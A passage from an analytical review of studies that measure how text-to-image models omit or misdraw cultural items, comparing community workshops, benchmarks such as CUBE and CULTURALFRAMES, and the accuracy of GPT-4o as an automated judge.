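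Evaluators from Kazakhstan found Uzbek, Kyrgyz, Mongolian, Chinese, Russian and Georgian features in pictures of their country, and South Koreans found Chinese and Japanese features in pictures of theirs. Workshop participants discussed canjeero, a Somali flatbread that a model may confuse with chapati or Ethiopian injera. A participant from Myanmar said he had tried detailed descriptions of Rohingya people and things on almost every AI platform, and the faces and objects always came out very different from what he had described.

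His account also describes the effort of getting a usable image, which an evaluator who sees only the last attempt would miss. Kiden and colleagues found that people from minority cultures needed more attempts to get a usable image, if they could get one at all.

### What people missed in open requests

Complaints about open-ended requests were harder to settle. One Pakistani participant reviewed images for "People spending their day in Peshawar", saw a dusty street with a few rickshaws, and said the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork were missing. Ugandan evaluators in Kiden and colleagues' study saw only rural scenes and poorer people, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital.

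A student in Karnataka asked for an image of Indian children greeting their elders with respect and got one of a child shaking hands with an elderly person. The student had expected the child to touch the elder's feet. A researcher compiling a list of dishes, monuments and clothes would probably not think of that gesture, and finding such omissions is a large part of these studies' value. Other researchers have since used workshops to write scoring rubrics, as in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026).

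The evidence about Nigerian breakfasts is weaker. None of the breakfast pictures met the Nigerian evaluators' expectations, and one evaluator said none showed a typical Igbo breakfast. But the Igbo are one of Nigeria's many peoples, and a Yoruba or Hausa evaluator might have accepted the same pictures. Three pictures per prompt are also too few to show that a model never generates an Igbo breakfast.

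Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, used larger sets of images. They interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users and showed them 50 images for each of two prompts about their own nationality or gender, such as "a front-facing photo of a person from Canada". The images were portraits, so participants noticed missing groups of people rather than missing dishes or buildings. A Canadian man of Asian descent saw nobody he could identify with among the tall, bearded white men. An Argentinian man noticed that his country's black and brown people were missing. A woman from Bangladesh saw no women in the pictures of a "person" from Bangladesh, and then found nobody from her Indigenous community in the 50 pictures of Bangladeshi women. "We're small but we're there," she said.

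Her result is less surprising if her community is small. If, hypothetically, one Bangladeshi woman in a hundred belonged to it, fifty portraits of randomly chosen Bangladeshi women would still leave it out about 60 per cent of the time. An Indian man from a city made a similar complaint about a hundred portraits. He understood why most looked rural, since most Indians live in the countryside, but he had expected one or two to look like him, and none did. About a third of Indians live in towns and cities, so if he judged the portraits correctly, chance is not a plausible explanation.

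The Bangladeshi woman's complaint may still be valid even if the group concerned is small. Dev and colleagues' standard disregards a group's size, so by that standard she had found a gap, though it would still need to be checked over several hundred pictures to see if it persists.

Ghosh and colleagues also asked 133 online workers to choose 20 of 50 pictures of "a person" and rank them by how well they matched expectations. The picture workers most often placed in the top two rows was not typical of the set, ranking 40th of 50 in average similarity to the other pictures. A model can evidently produce images people want even when most of its images are different.

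### Whether erasure was the most common failure

Rastogi and colleagues say that the most common failure in PLACES was that models could not draw culturally significant objects correctly, and they class this as erasure. Their method supports a narrower claim.

The submission form listed four harms (sexually explicit images, violent or graphic images, stereotypes and bias, and hate symbols or harassment) but not erasure. A student who got a burger instead of vada pav could tick "stereotypes and bias", or tick "other" and write a comment. The finding about erasure comes from these comments, which students also wrote when they ticked "other" for the trick used in a prompt. Comments accompany 15.3 per cent of the submissions, or about 4,000 images. The students in Kano commented on only 0.3 per cent of theirs, roughly 15 images, so the researchers excluded Nigeria from this part of the analysis.

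A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then grouped the comments from each of the other three places. The researchers asked it for 60 themes in three rounds of 20, with up to ten examples under each theme. Two of the researchers read the examples and labelled the groups, using Corvi and colleagues' categories of erasure, stereotyping and demeaning for the representational harms.

This method is reasonable for discovering kinds of failure but unreliable for measuring how common each one is. A complaint that appears in 500 comments and one that appears in ten could each end up as a single group of ten examples. The language model also had instructions to look for harms that the four named options did not cover, which favours erasure over stereotyping.

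Across all the submissions, students ticked "stereotypes and bias" more often than any other harm. Some may have ticked it to report missing dishes or costumes because it was the closest available label, but it is impossible to tell how many from the ticks alone. The evidence therefore shows that in three of the four places, erasure was the leading theme among complaints that did not fit the form, but not that erasure was more common than stereotyping.

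A better count of the same submissions also couldn't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the students were looking for failures. The research team encouraged them to write prompts around local metaphors and symbols that a model might misinterpret, and discouraged short, broad prompts such as "Indian man". The dataset has no entries for prompts that produced twelve good pictures, so the total number of attempts is unknown. Students flagged an average of 1.19 images per prompt, but they may have left other bad images in the grid unflagged, because each submission required four answers and one bad image was enough to make the point.

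The missing total also prevents a fair comparison of the seven models. A model with more flagged images might be worse at drawing local things, or students might have seen its images more often. The other studies are no better suited to ranking models. Qadri and colleagues looked at two images from each of two models per prompt and say their work is not a systematic evaluation of any model. Kiden and colleagues used only Gemini, and Ghosh and colleagues used only Stable Diffusion 2.1.

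Kiden and colleagues noticed that Gemini produced suspiciously similar images when it received similar prompts within a short time, even from different users. They suspected that the app was reusing stored work from earlier requests, but could not confirm this from outside. If they were right, some of the sameness that evaluators saw came from the app rather than from what the model had learned.

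All these systems are also old by late-2026 standards. PLACES used models such as Imagen 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Kiden and colleagues did their evaluation in 2025. A current model may draw Saraswati with her veena, but someone would have to rerun the prompt to check.

### Whether people from one culture agree

One person's report does not establish what others from the same culture would say. Kiden and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. They calculated it for seven questions about each image, such as whether it was coherent, stereotypical or satisfying. The average was 0.53 for the Pakistani group, 0.42 for the Irish group, 0.01 for the South Korean group and −0.06 for the Nigerian group, which is slightly worse than chance.

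The Swiss average of 0.29 is misleading because it includes two yes-or-no questions on which the Swiss evaluators agreed perfectly, calling every image stereotypical and none demeaning. Their average on the other five questions was 0.01. All these figures are rough because each group had about three people, and none of the seven questions was directly about missing elements. Still, the figures give little reason to assume that one evaluator's judgment represents a whole country's.

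When evaluators disagree, one of them may know more than the others. One picture of "a person in Switzerland" showed Bavarian lederhosen. Two French-speaking Swiss evaluators gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the only German speaker gave it 1 because the clothes were southern German. Averaging the three scores would give 3.3 and hide the error.

In the South Asian focus groups, a Dalit academic (Dalits are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy) observed that pictures of a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, showed an upper-caste celebration. Qadri and colleagues report that participants from an oppressed caste described in depth how the images portrayed Dalits, while other participants did not. If she had not taken part, the study might not have recorded that omission.

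Who takes part therefore heavily affects what these studies can find. Qadri and colleagues required participants to know English and think the group may largely reflect the urban upper classes. Everyone who contributed to PLACES was at a university. Some contributors reported on cultures from outside the region where they were studying. Students in Punjab tested vada pav, a Mumbai snack, and students in Karnataka reported that Onam, a harvest festival from neighbouring Kerala, was shown as a scene of mourning. These students may have come from those places or simply known about them.

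Researchers have handled the problem of who speaks for a culture in different ways. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed at most two people from any country and refuse to treat their comments as representative, because that would repeat the homogenising they criticise in the images. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), members of each disability community work with one designated lead to agree on how they want to appear, and the lead then rates images for the community.

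A large survey avoids relying on a few people's views but loses detail. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries on which parts of identity mattered most to their culture. Religion or tradition was the most common choice, and 48 per cent included it in their three answers. This could help researchers decide which subjects to test. But the questions were about attitudes, not particular images, so the answers cannot show whether a wedding picture lacks something.

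### Absences that people want

van Liemt and colleagues also asked whether any part of people's culture should never appear in generative AI, and report that the limits people set particularly concerned religion and tradition. Some participants in the smaller studies had similar reservations. When a model failed to produce a print in the style of kalamkari, a traditional Indian textile art, one Indian participant in Qadri and colleagues' study was wary of fixing the failure. Easy copies, this participant argued, could push the people who practise the art further into obscurity. A Pakistani participant doubted that the models could ever be fair, given how much one-sided material already exists, and wondered whether it would be better to opt out.

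In Kiden and colleagues' workshops, one participant proposed that a model should refuse some requests about a community and tell the user that it lacks information or permission. A test that counts every missing item as a failure would penalise a model for refusing. An evaluator would need to ask whether the community wanted the item in the picture before calling its absence erasure.

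## Tests that ask for a named dish, building or occasion

Unlike community reports, a benchmark can give a failure rate because its makers choose the prompts in advance. They list items, ask a model to draw each one, have people or software check whether the item appears, and average the results. Each of these steps affects what the score means.

### From a database to a score

Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues introduced CUBE, an early benchmark of this kind, in *Beyond Aesthetics* (2024). CUBE covers dishes, landmarks and art (including clothing and dance) from Brazil, France, India, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Turkey and the United States.

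The items come from Wikidata, a public database of linked entries. A program started at general entries such as "dish", followed the links to kinds and examples, and kept each one that had a country attached. "Bread" has no country, so the program went one step further, to filone, an Italian loaf. Four such steps produced about 500,000 entries, many of them wrong. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, removed entries it classified as not belonging and added popular items that were missing, which left about 300,000.

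The team chose roughly 1,000 of these for the test, using the number of Google results in each country as a measure of popularity. Result counts can be misleading, so people from each country checked the choices by hand. The Van Museum in Turkey, for example, had 35.5 million results because its name contains a common English word.

Imagen 2 and Stable Diffusion XL generated pictures of the items. Three raters from the relevant country judged whether each picture showed something one might see there. If it did, they scored how closely it matched the named item on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant somewhat similar but with noticeable differences.

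Imagen 2 averaged 3.4 for American dishes, 3.1 for French, 2.8 for Indian, 2.7 for Nigerian, 2.6 for Italian, 2.4 for Japanese, 2.2 for Turkish and 1.9 for Brazilian. Stable Diffusion XL scored lower for every country's dishes except American ones. Kannen and colleagues' conclusion that countries of the Global South, such as Brazil, Turkey and Nigeria, get lower scores is only roughly true. Imagen 2's average across dishes, landmarks and art puts Japan (2.5) at the bottom with Nigeria and Brazil (both 2.4), and India (3.3) above Italy (3.1).

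The raters also scored how realistic each picture looked. Imagen 2's pictures of Brazilian dishes had the highest realism score of any country's food, 4.4 out of 5, but they were its least accurate, and most did not show the food in the prompt.

### Counting several items in one picture

Many prompts name more than one thing, and a picture may include some and omit others. The Component Inclusion Score gives partial credit. For one picture, it is

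*S* = (number of named items found in the picture) ÷ *K*

where *K* is the number of items that the prompt names. The score for a model is the average of *S* over all the pictures. With *M* prompts and *N* pictures for each, that means adding up every *S* and dividing by *M* × *N*.

Suppose a tester makes two pictures for each of two prompts and scores each picture by the share of the prompt's two named items it shows. The first prompt names jollof rice and fried plantain. One picture shows both and scores 1, and the other shows only the rice and scores 0.5. The second prompt names a gele and a kora. One picture shows the gele but has a guitar in place of the kora, so it scores 0.5, and the other shows neither item and scores 0. The average over the four pictures is 0.5. A model that always drew the rice and the gele but never the plantain or the kora would also average 0.5, so a tester can't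 tell from the average alone that some items never appear.

In *Deconstructing Bias*, Said, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) applied this score, which other researchers had devised, to 2,400 pictures from three older open models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, Realistic Vision 1.4 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Items from countries that they regard as marginalised scored lower than mainstream ones in every category. The gap was widest for flags (0.49 against 0.88), followed by monuments (0.61 against 0.88) and vehicles (0.73 against 0.92). It was small for clothing (0.65 against 0.71) and food (0.81 against 0.87). In their conclusion they report a shortfall of 30 to 44 per cent, but that range describes only monuments and flags, and the shortfall for food was 7 per cent.

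Said and colleagues checked the images automatically, partly with CLIP, a model that estimates how well a picture fits a piece of text. They acknowledge that CLIP itself has a Western bias, and report that it labelled a Japanese tea ceremony as Chinese in 33 per cent of cases. A checker that can't recognise a dish may accept a picture of any similar-looking dish, or reject an accurate one. A score of 0.81 for food from marginalised countries may therefore reflect the checker's errors as much as the image models' ability to depict that food.

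### Dishes supplied by the people who eat them

People who knew the food gave much lower figures. *The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) describes World Wide Dishes, a dataset built by asking volunteers to submit dishes from their own cultures. Local organisers shared a web form through their social networks in April and May 2024. The form worked on slow mobile connections, and about 62 per cent of those who contributed used a phone. Contributors supplied 765 dishes with names in 131 languages.

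The team then tested DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 dishes from each of five African countries and on a set of American dishes. Fifty-two reviewers from the six countries judged the pictures. The table gives the percentage of reviews in which the reviewer said the picture showed the right dish.

| Country | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 5.1 | 28.8 | 9.5 |
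| Cameroon | 19.0 | 14.6 | 3.0 |
| Kenya | 22.8 | 39.3 | 16.2 |
| Nigeria | 18.0 | 15.6 | 4.4 |
| South Africa | 31.9 | 54.1 | 16.4 |
| United States | 76.9 | 83.2 | 41.6 |

The individual figures are rough, since only four reviewers covered Nigeria, but the gap between the American dishes and the rest is too large to be explained by the small number of reviewers. The gap could also depend on how well known the chosen dishes are. The team chose dishes from different regions of each country and added to the contributors' American dishes to make that set comparably varied.

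Most failures were substitutions. Reviewers of DALL-E 3's Cameroonian pictures saw food 95 per cent of the time but the right food only 15 per cent. When the models could not depict an African dish, they tended to draw a generic soup or stew with assorted vegetables, but sometimes drew an ingredient instead. A request for *ila alasepo*, a Nigerian okra soup, produced raw okra, and a request for *mashonza*, a South African stew of mopane worms, produced a bowl of worms.

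DALL-E did not produce pictures of dishes from Sudan or Eritrea, or of *maharagwe ya nazi*, a Kenyan and Tanzanian dish of kidney beans in coconut milk, so the reviewers had no pictures of them to assess. Magomere and colleagues attribute the last refusal to the dish's name, which resembles an offensive English word. A benchmark that scores only finished pictures would miss all of these omissions.

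### What the lists leave out

Volunteers can name dishes that a database lacks. Magomere and colleagues compared 765 dishes from volunteers with World Cuisines, a list of 2,414 dishes that other researchers had drawn from Wikipedia and related sites. The list lacked 462 of the volunteers' dishes, though this count is approximate because the comparison matched names by spelling and many dishes have more than one name.

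The longer list was also unevenly detailed. It had ten separate entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for "pottage", listed under many countries. In Nigeria, pottage is a category, like soup, and the volunteers had submitted three kinds: *adalu*, *úkwà* and *akìdì*. The picture attached to the single entry showed potato pottage with truffle. A model tested on a benchmark built from that list could be scored as drawing "pottage" correctly without being tested on a Nigerian one.

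CUBE's method has similar weaknesses. A dish reaches the list only if a Wikidata editor has created an entry and given it a country, or if GPT-4 Turbo generates its name. GPT-4 Turbo may also delete a genuine dish that it does not recognise, and selecting items by Google results favours those that people already write about online. The remaining items probably appear in image models' training pictures, so scores based on them are likely to be too high, and more so for Nigeria than for Italy. Kannen and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata reflects global inequalities in who produces knowledge, and say that work with communities should complement it.

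Lists from volunteers have different gaps. World Wide Dishes has 88 dishes from Nigeria and 85 from Kenya, but only six from Italy and one each from Peru and Vietnam. The submission form was in English and spread through personal contacts, so coverage depends on who knew whom. A team that wants to test Peruvian food would have to collect another list.

### What a failed request proves

A model may draw the wrong thing because the name alone gives it too little information. Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CuRe* by adding information to the prompt in steps. Their benchmark contains 300 items from 64 countries, taken from Wikimedia's network of linked entries, with 50 each for food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people. Every item has a name, a country and a category. The team tested six systems: FLUX.1, Ideogram 2.0, DALL-E 3 and three versions of Stable Diffusion.

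Their main example is banku, a Ghanaian staple made from fermented dough. A prompt with only the name produced a picture of a bank, and adding "Ghana" produced a man. Adding that banku is a type of dumpling produced food, but according to Rege and colleagues, a Ghanaian would say it looked like a generic dumpling. So the model did not link the word to food, and when the prompt supplied that link, it still did not depict what distinguishes banku from other dumplings.

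Extra information sometimes helps even less. A jebena is a clay coffee pot, but DALL-E 3's pictures for the prompt "jebena, from Ethiopia" did not resemble pottery at all.

Rege and colleagues turned the idea into a score by comparing pictures generated from an item's name with pictures generated from its category. They reason that a model that has learned what pierogi are will produce something like a dumpling from the prompt "pierogi". On a scale from 0 to 1, pierogi scored 0.83 and banku 0.49.

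The low score for banku is consistent with the picture of the bank, but an accurate picture might also score poorly. Pierogi are filled parcels, much like what a model probably draws for "dumpling". Banku is a smooth ball of dough without a filling, so even a perfect picture of it might look unlike the model's usual dumpling. The score therefore depends both on whether a model knows the item and on how typical the item is of a category that somebody else chose.

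If a model repeatedly fails to draw a thing requested by name, it does not link that name to the thing, but it might still draw the thing from a detailed description. The model may link the thing to a different spelling, or the name may have another meaning in English, as when a request for an Ewe surgeon produced a surgeon operating on a sheep.

These tests also don't measure whether a model would include the item without being asked. A model that draws a good gele on request may never include one when the prompt doesn't mention it. Another model might include headties in Nigerian wedding scenes but fail when a user asks for a "gele", if its training captions said "wedding guests in Nigeria" and never used that word.

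### Asking for a kind of thing, then asking for corrections

Some tests name a category and a country but no particular item. *Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used prompts such as "Traditional house in Kenya, photorealistic". The prompts covered China, India, Kenya, South Korea, Nigeria and the United States, and 36 kinds of subject, from snacks to soldiers. Each prompt had a traditional version, a modern version and one that mentioned no period. Five open models generated the images: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 [schnell], HiDream-I1-Dev, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1-Large.

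The team also left the country out of some prompts. A program sorted each model's pictures into groups by appearance and compared how each country's pictures were spread across the groups. Pictures from prompts with no country were closest to the American ones, at 0.89 on a scale where higher means more alike. China and South Korea also scored 0.89, and Kenya and Nigeria 0.86.

The match with the United States supports the claim that a bride and groom, a chef or a farmer will look American unless the prompt says otherwise. The other two pairs are harder to interpret. Seo and colleagues say the models understate differences between neighbouring countries, but some scenes in Kenya and Nigeria do look alike. A comparison with photographs would show whether the generated pictures are too similar.

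A user who notices that something is missing can ask an editing model to fix the picture. The team tested this by asking five editing models, five times in a row, to change an image to represent a given subject in a given country. Reviewers from that country then compared the original with the results of the first, third and fifth edits. The reviewers' scores fell sharply in most cases, while CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, stayed level or rose slightly.

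Part of that fall may have nothing to do with culture, because the reviewers' score averages cultural representation with image quality, and repeated editing can reduce image quality. Other trials give clearer evidence of cultural failure. When the team asked for a scene in the style of another country, the models often changed the colours and added generic props but left the rest of the scene unchanged. In another trial, the models had to add a background, writing in the local script, food, clothing and traditional accessories to an image of a plain green mannequin. They had trouble with the writing and with fine cultural details. A user whose wedding picture lacks a gele can't count on editors like these to add a convincing one.

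### What the prompt states and what it leaves unstated

The tests described so far check for an item that the prompt names, or compare pictures without checking for any particular item. In *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge pictures against both what the prompt states and what it implies. One prompt is "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding". The couple and the vows are explicit expectations, since the prompt mentions them. A sacred fire and an officiating priest are implicit expectations, which someone familiar with Hindu weddings would have without being told.

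The benchmark covers Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. Its subjects are greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and important dates, so it includes customs that a list of objects would miss. The material comes from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website that describes the customs of the country's migrant populations and draws on interviews with communities.

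The team used a language model, GPT-4o, to write short prompts from passages in the Atlas. A passage about respect for elders in India, for example, became "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple". Three people from each country checked every prompt that passed an automatic filter, and the team kept those that at least two of the three recognised as a scene from their culture. This left 983 prompts, between 90 and 110 for each country. The Atlas had too little about South African family life, so the benchmark has no prompts on that subject.

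Four models each made one picture per prompt: GPT-Image from OpenAI, Imagen 3 from Google, and two open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux. Imagen 3 refused 290 prompts, mostly because of a policy against depicting children. This is a serious limitation because the test includes family life. GPT-Image refused five. The final set has 3,637 pictures.

Three people from the relevant country rated each picture. They had to be nationals who were born and spent most of their childhood there and, except for the raters for China, still lived there. They gave 1 if the picture fully matched the prompt, 0.5 if it partly matched and 0 if it failed. A rater who gave less than 1 had to explain what was wrong and say whether the fault lay in something stated in the prompt, something unstated or both.

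The instructions give the example of a prompt for people offering flowers to a statue of Saraswati. The people, flowers and statue are explicit expectations, while a suitable setting, appropriate clothing and the goddess's usual features, such as her veena, are implicit. A Saraswati with a guitar, like the one students in Punjab reported, would fail on an implicit expectation even though the prompt names her.

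### How often each kind of expectation was missed

Raters gave less than full marks 44 per cent of the time. Of those ratings, 50.3 per cent faulted only something explicit, 31.2 per cent only something implicit, and 17.9 per cent both. Nayak and colleagues report that explicit expectations accounted for 68 per cent of the failures and implicit ones for 49 per cent, with ratings that faulted both counted in each figure. These are shares of the failures, not of what prompts state. As shares of all ratings, explicit faults come to about 30 per cent and implicit ones to about 22 per cent.

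These results also don't establish that models meet implicit expectations better than explicit ones. Nobody listed the implicit elements for each picture in advance, so the share that models missed is unknown. For a Hindu wedding, one rater may expect five unstated elements and another only the fire.

Many of the explicit faults had little to do with culture. Raters complained that they could not see a hug in a picture meant to show two German friends hugging at a café, and that there was hardly any queue in one meant to show Canadians queuing for the Boxing Day sales. Other complaints were clearly cultural. A Chinese rater objected to the porridge in a picture of the Laba Festival because real Laba porridge has at least eight ingredients.

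The line between the two categories is also blurred. Raters often marked words such as "Iranian" or "Brazilian" as the part of the prompt that had gone wrong, sometimes because the picture lacked anything specific to the country, even though the prompt didn't name the missing thing.

On prompts that all four models had drawn, GPT-Image averaged 0.85 for matching the prompt, Imagen 3 0.79, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 0.66 and Flux 0.63. Explicit faults made up the largest share of errors for the two weakest models. GPT-Image had the fewest errors, split about evenly between explicit and implicit. This suggests that as models get better at following prompts, implicit expectations account for a larger share of the remaining errors, though a comparison of four models from different companies cannot establish a trend.

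GPT-Image consistently matched prompts best across the ten countries, followed by Imagen 3. Of the two open models, Stable Diffusion did better except in Germany, Poland and Iran. The next table combines the four models and uses only the 2,248 pictures that both men and women rated. The last column describes the raters' complaints in each country.

| Country | Average from men | Average from women | Main subject of complaints |
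|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.82 | 0.84 | Explicit elements |
| Germany | 0.80 | 0.82 | Explicit elements |
| South Africa | 0.84 | 0.77 | Both about equally |
| India | 0.80 | 0.73 | Both about equally |
| Canada | 0.73 | 0.80 | Explicit elements |
| Chile | 0.68 | 0.80 | Implicit elements, by a smaller margin |
| Poland | 0.74 | 0.72 | Explicit elements |
| Iran | 0.68 | 0.74 | Implicit elements |
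| China | 0.70 | 0.60 | Both about equally |
| Japan | 0.60 | 0.53 | Implicit elements |

Nayak and colleagues read the complaints as a sign that models fail more on implicit expectations in Asia and the Middle East than in Europe and the Americas. The main complaints from Japan and Iran, about missing rituals, clothing and local settings, fit this pattern, but those from Chile do not. The column also lists only what people complained about, not how often the models left something out.

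Comparing scores between countries is also risky because raters in different places may mark differently. Raters in the Asian countries tended to give lower scores on several criteria, including image quality. In CUBE, too, Japanese raters gave Imagen 2's dishes and landmarks the lowest realism scores of any country. Japan's position at the bottom of the table may therefore be partly due to stricter raters. Raters over 45 also gave lower scores on average (0.68) than those under 25 (0.75). Comparisons between models within one country are safer because the same group of raters judged them all.

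### Whether the misses persist and whether naming the item helps

With only one picture per prompt, some omissions could have been due to chance. Nayak and colleagues checked 20 prompts from India, Poland and China that had already drawn complaints, using four pictures for each. For every prompt, the same fault appeared in at least three of the four pictures. When the prompt described visitors removing their shoes before entering a Hindu temple, people still had their shoes on in all four. A prompt about Polish children floating a Marzanna, a doll that represents winter, down a river never produced the doll. The team chose prompts with known faults, so the check shows that such faults recur when a prompt is repeated but doesn't measure how common they are across prompts.

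The team also took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, add details about the setting, people, objects and atmosphere. When Flux generated pictures from the longer prompts, its average score from an automated judge rose from 7.3 to 8.4 out of 10. This suggests that Flux could draw some of the things it had been leaving out. The evidence is limited, because no people rated the new pictures, and a second attempt at the lowest-scoring prompts would probably have scored somewhat higher even without the added details.

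All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, including those in the study that Seo and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, and the scores of DALL-E 2 or even GPT-Image cannot show how well the new model draws banku. Newer models may well do better overall, but not necessarily for every country. DALL-E 3 drew the right dish more often than DALL-E 2 for Algeria, Kenya, South Africa and the United States, but less often for Cameroon and Nigeria.

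## Who decides what should be in the picture, and whether a machine can check it

When Nayak and colleagues asked people about unstated expectations, each rater decided alone what a Hindu wedding should contain. A repeatable test needs a list of expected elements, written by someone who hasn't seen the pictures, and a person or program to compare each picture with the list. People disagree about who should write the list, and programs make mistakes in applying it.

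### Turning conversations into criteria

Nari Johnson and colleagues tried to solve both problems in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. They held online workshops between December 2024 and April 2025 with ten blind or low-vision people in the United Kingdom, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, neighbouring states in southern India. Research team members from these communities chose two objects for each community.

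The British objects were a guide cane, which a blind person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing notes and reading them by touch. The objects from Kerala were the Kasavu saree, an off-white saree with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat. The objects from Tamil Nadu were the mridangam, a two-headed drum, and pallanguzhi, a board game played with shells or seeds.

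Participants went through 10 or 16 pictures of an object, most of them generated, and said whether a company could show each one to the public, and why. They then listed what a good picture of the object must include. Blind participants brought a partner of their choice, usually a sighted friend or relative, and a facilitator read out a description of every picture.

The researchers sorted these comments into visible features and the reasons people gave for caring about them. For example, canes with crooked handles reminded participants of walking sticks, which mostly sighted people use, so "No curved (crooked) handles" became a criterion. The reasons became headings that explain the criteria. All three communities cared whether the object could serve its purpose and whether a viewer could tell it from similar things.

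The team dropped features that participants thought minor or disagreed about, such as red reflective tape on a cane. The six finished rubrics contain 48 yes-or-no criteria, between 5 and 10 for each object, and a picture passes only if it meets all of them. Even if a model met each criterion 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 59 per cent of its pictures would pass a rubric with five criteria, and only 39 per cent would pass one with nine.

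As a check, the researchers applied the rubrics to the workshop pictures. The results matched the majority verdict of participants for 90 per cent of the pictures of canes and notetakers and 83 per cent of the Indian ones. This is weak confirmation, because the same verdicts had shaped the rubrics. Participants had also disagreed on a third of the pictures, and on 63 per cent of those showing pallanguzhi.

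### A braille notetaker, criterion by criterion

The team generated 50 new pictures of each object, ten from each of five models. The researcher who had run the relevant workshops marked whether each picture met each criterion. An automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, did the same five times, and the team averaged its results. The table gives the percentage of notetaker pictures that met each criterion.

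| Criterion | According to the researcher | According to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Thin rectangular box | 90 | 88 |
| Shows braille | 76 | 86 |
| Braille is raised, not on a screen | 76 | 57 |
| Braille is valid, in cells of 3 or 4 rows and 2 columns | 10 | 66 |
| Has a QWERTY keyboard or a correctly arranged braille one | 34 | 34 |
| Not a pen and paper | 98 | 89 |
| Not a laptop with a screen | 92 | 67 |
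| Not a calculator with a screen | 76 | 95 |
| Not a manual typewriter | 100 | 100 |
| Meets all nine | 8 | 20 |

A braille character occupies a cell two dots wide and three or four dots tall. Most of the pictures had dots on them, but only one in ten had dots in proper cells. The other dotted pictures substituted a generic texture for writing. Most sighted viewers would probably miss this substitution, because rows of meaningless dots look like braille to someone who can't read it.

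GPT-4o missed the fault too. Its verdicts on whether the braille was valid agreed with the researcher's for 39 per cent of the pictures, which is worse than tossing a coin. For keyboards, GPT-4o and the researcher agreed on only 74 per cent of the pictures, and their totals matched because the errors in each direction cancelled out.

Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-4o write its own criteria. Those for the notetaker included "a screen or output display for visual feedback", which many of these devices lack because a blind user cannot see one. They also included rows of raised dots, but not how the dots should be arranged. A picture with a screen and meaningless dots could therefore satisfy GPT-4o's rubric but fail the participants' rubric.

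GPT-4o's rubric for the mridangam left out the black disc on each drumhead, which gives the drum its tone. Its rubric for the guide cane required a red band, although the researchers learned in the workshops that red tape often means the user is deafblind. It did much better on the saree, where its main error was to allow silk as well as cotton. The comparison covers only one rubric per object from a model released in 2024, so a current model might write better ones.

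### How many pictures passed

Only 44 of the 300 pictures passed, and 29 of those came from GPT Image-1, the newest of the five models. The table shows the percentage that the researchers judged to have passed, and each model's figure is based on ten pictures.

| Object | GPT Image-1 | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Flux.1 Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 90 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
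| Braille notetaker | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pallanguzhi | 80 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mridangam | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kasavu saree | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Chundan Vallam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An image can fail because it adds something wrong as well as because it leaves something out. Every mridangam from the four older models lacked the black disc. GPT Image-1's drums failed mainly because they had decorative patterns on the body that a real mridangam wouldn't have.

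The models also received different prompts. Stable Diffusion 3 produced food and buildings when asked for "a photo of a Chundan Vallam", so the researchers gave the Stable Diffusion and Flux models longer descriptions. For the Indian objects, these came from DALL-E 3's automatic prompt revision. Some of the descriptions conflict with the rubrics. The paper's example prompt for the saree describes it as "neatly folded" on a table, but the rubric requires visible pleats and drape. The example for the boat mentions "intricate carvings", but the rubric requires a plain bow. An image model that followed such a prompt would probably fail, so some of the zeros may be due to the language model that wrote the prompts.

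### How well the automated judge did

GPT-4o's overall verdicts agreed with the researchers' for 78 to 88 per cent of the pictures, depending on the object. Most of the pictures were failures, so a judge could also score well by rejecting everything. The last column of the table shows how often such a judge would have agreed with the researchers.

| Object | Passed by researcher (%) | Passed by GPT-4o (%) | Agreement (%) | Agreement if a judge rejected everything (%) |
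|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40 | 44 | 84 | 60 |
| Braille notetaker | 8 | 20 | 82 | 92 |
| Pallanguzhi | 18 | 12 | 78 | 82 |
| Mridangam | 10 | 21 | 84 | 90 |
| Kasavu saree | 12 | 21 | 88 | 88 |
| Chundan Vallam | 0 | 17 | 83 | 100 |

GPT-4o beat this crude rule only for the guide cane. It was too lenient for five of the six objects. On average it passed about ten of the 50 notetakers, and fewer than three of those ten met the rubric. With pallanguzhi it was too strict and recognised only 22 per cent of the acceptable boards.

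Its accuracy varied greatly between criteria. It agreed with the researcher 98 per cent of the time about whether a cane had white sections, but only 43 per cent of the time about the shape of the boat's stern. Some criteria, such as whether a drumhead is made of animal skin (46 per cent agreement), would be hard for anyone to judge from a picture.

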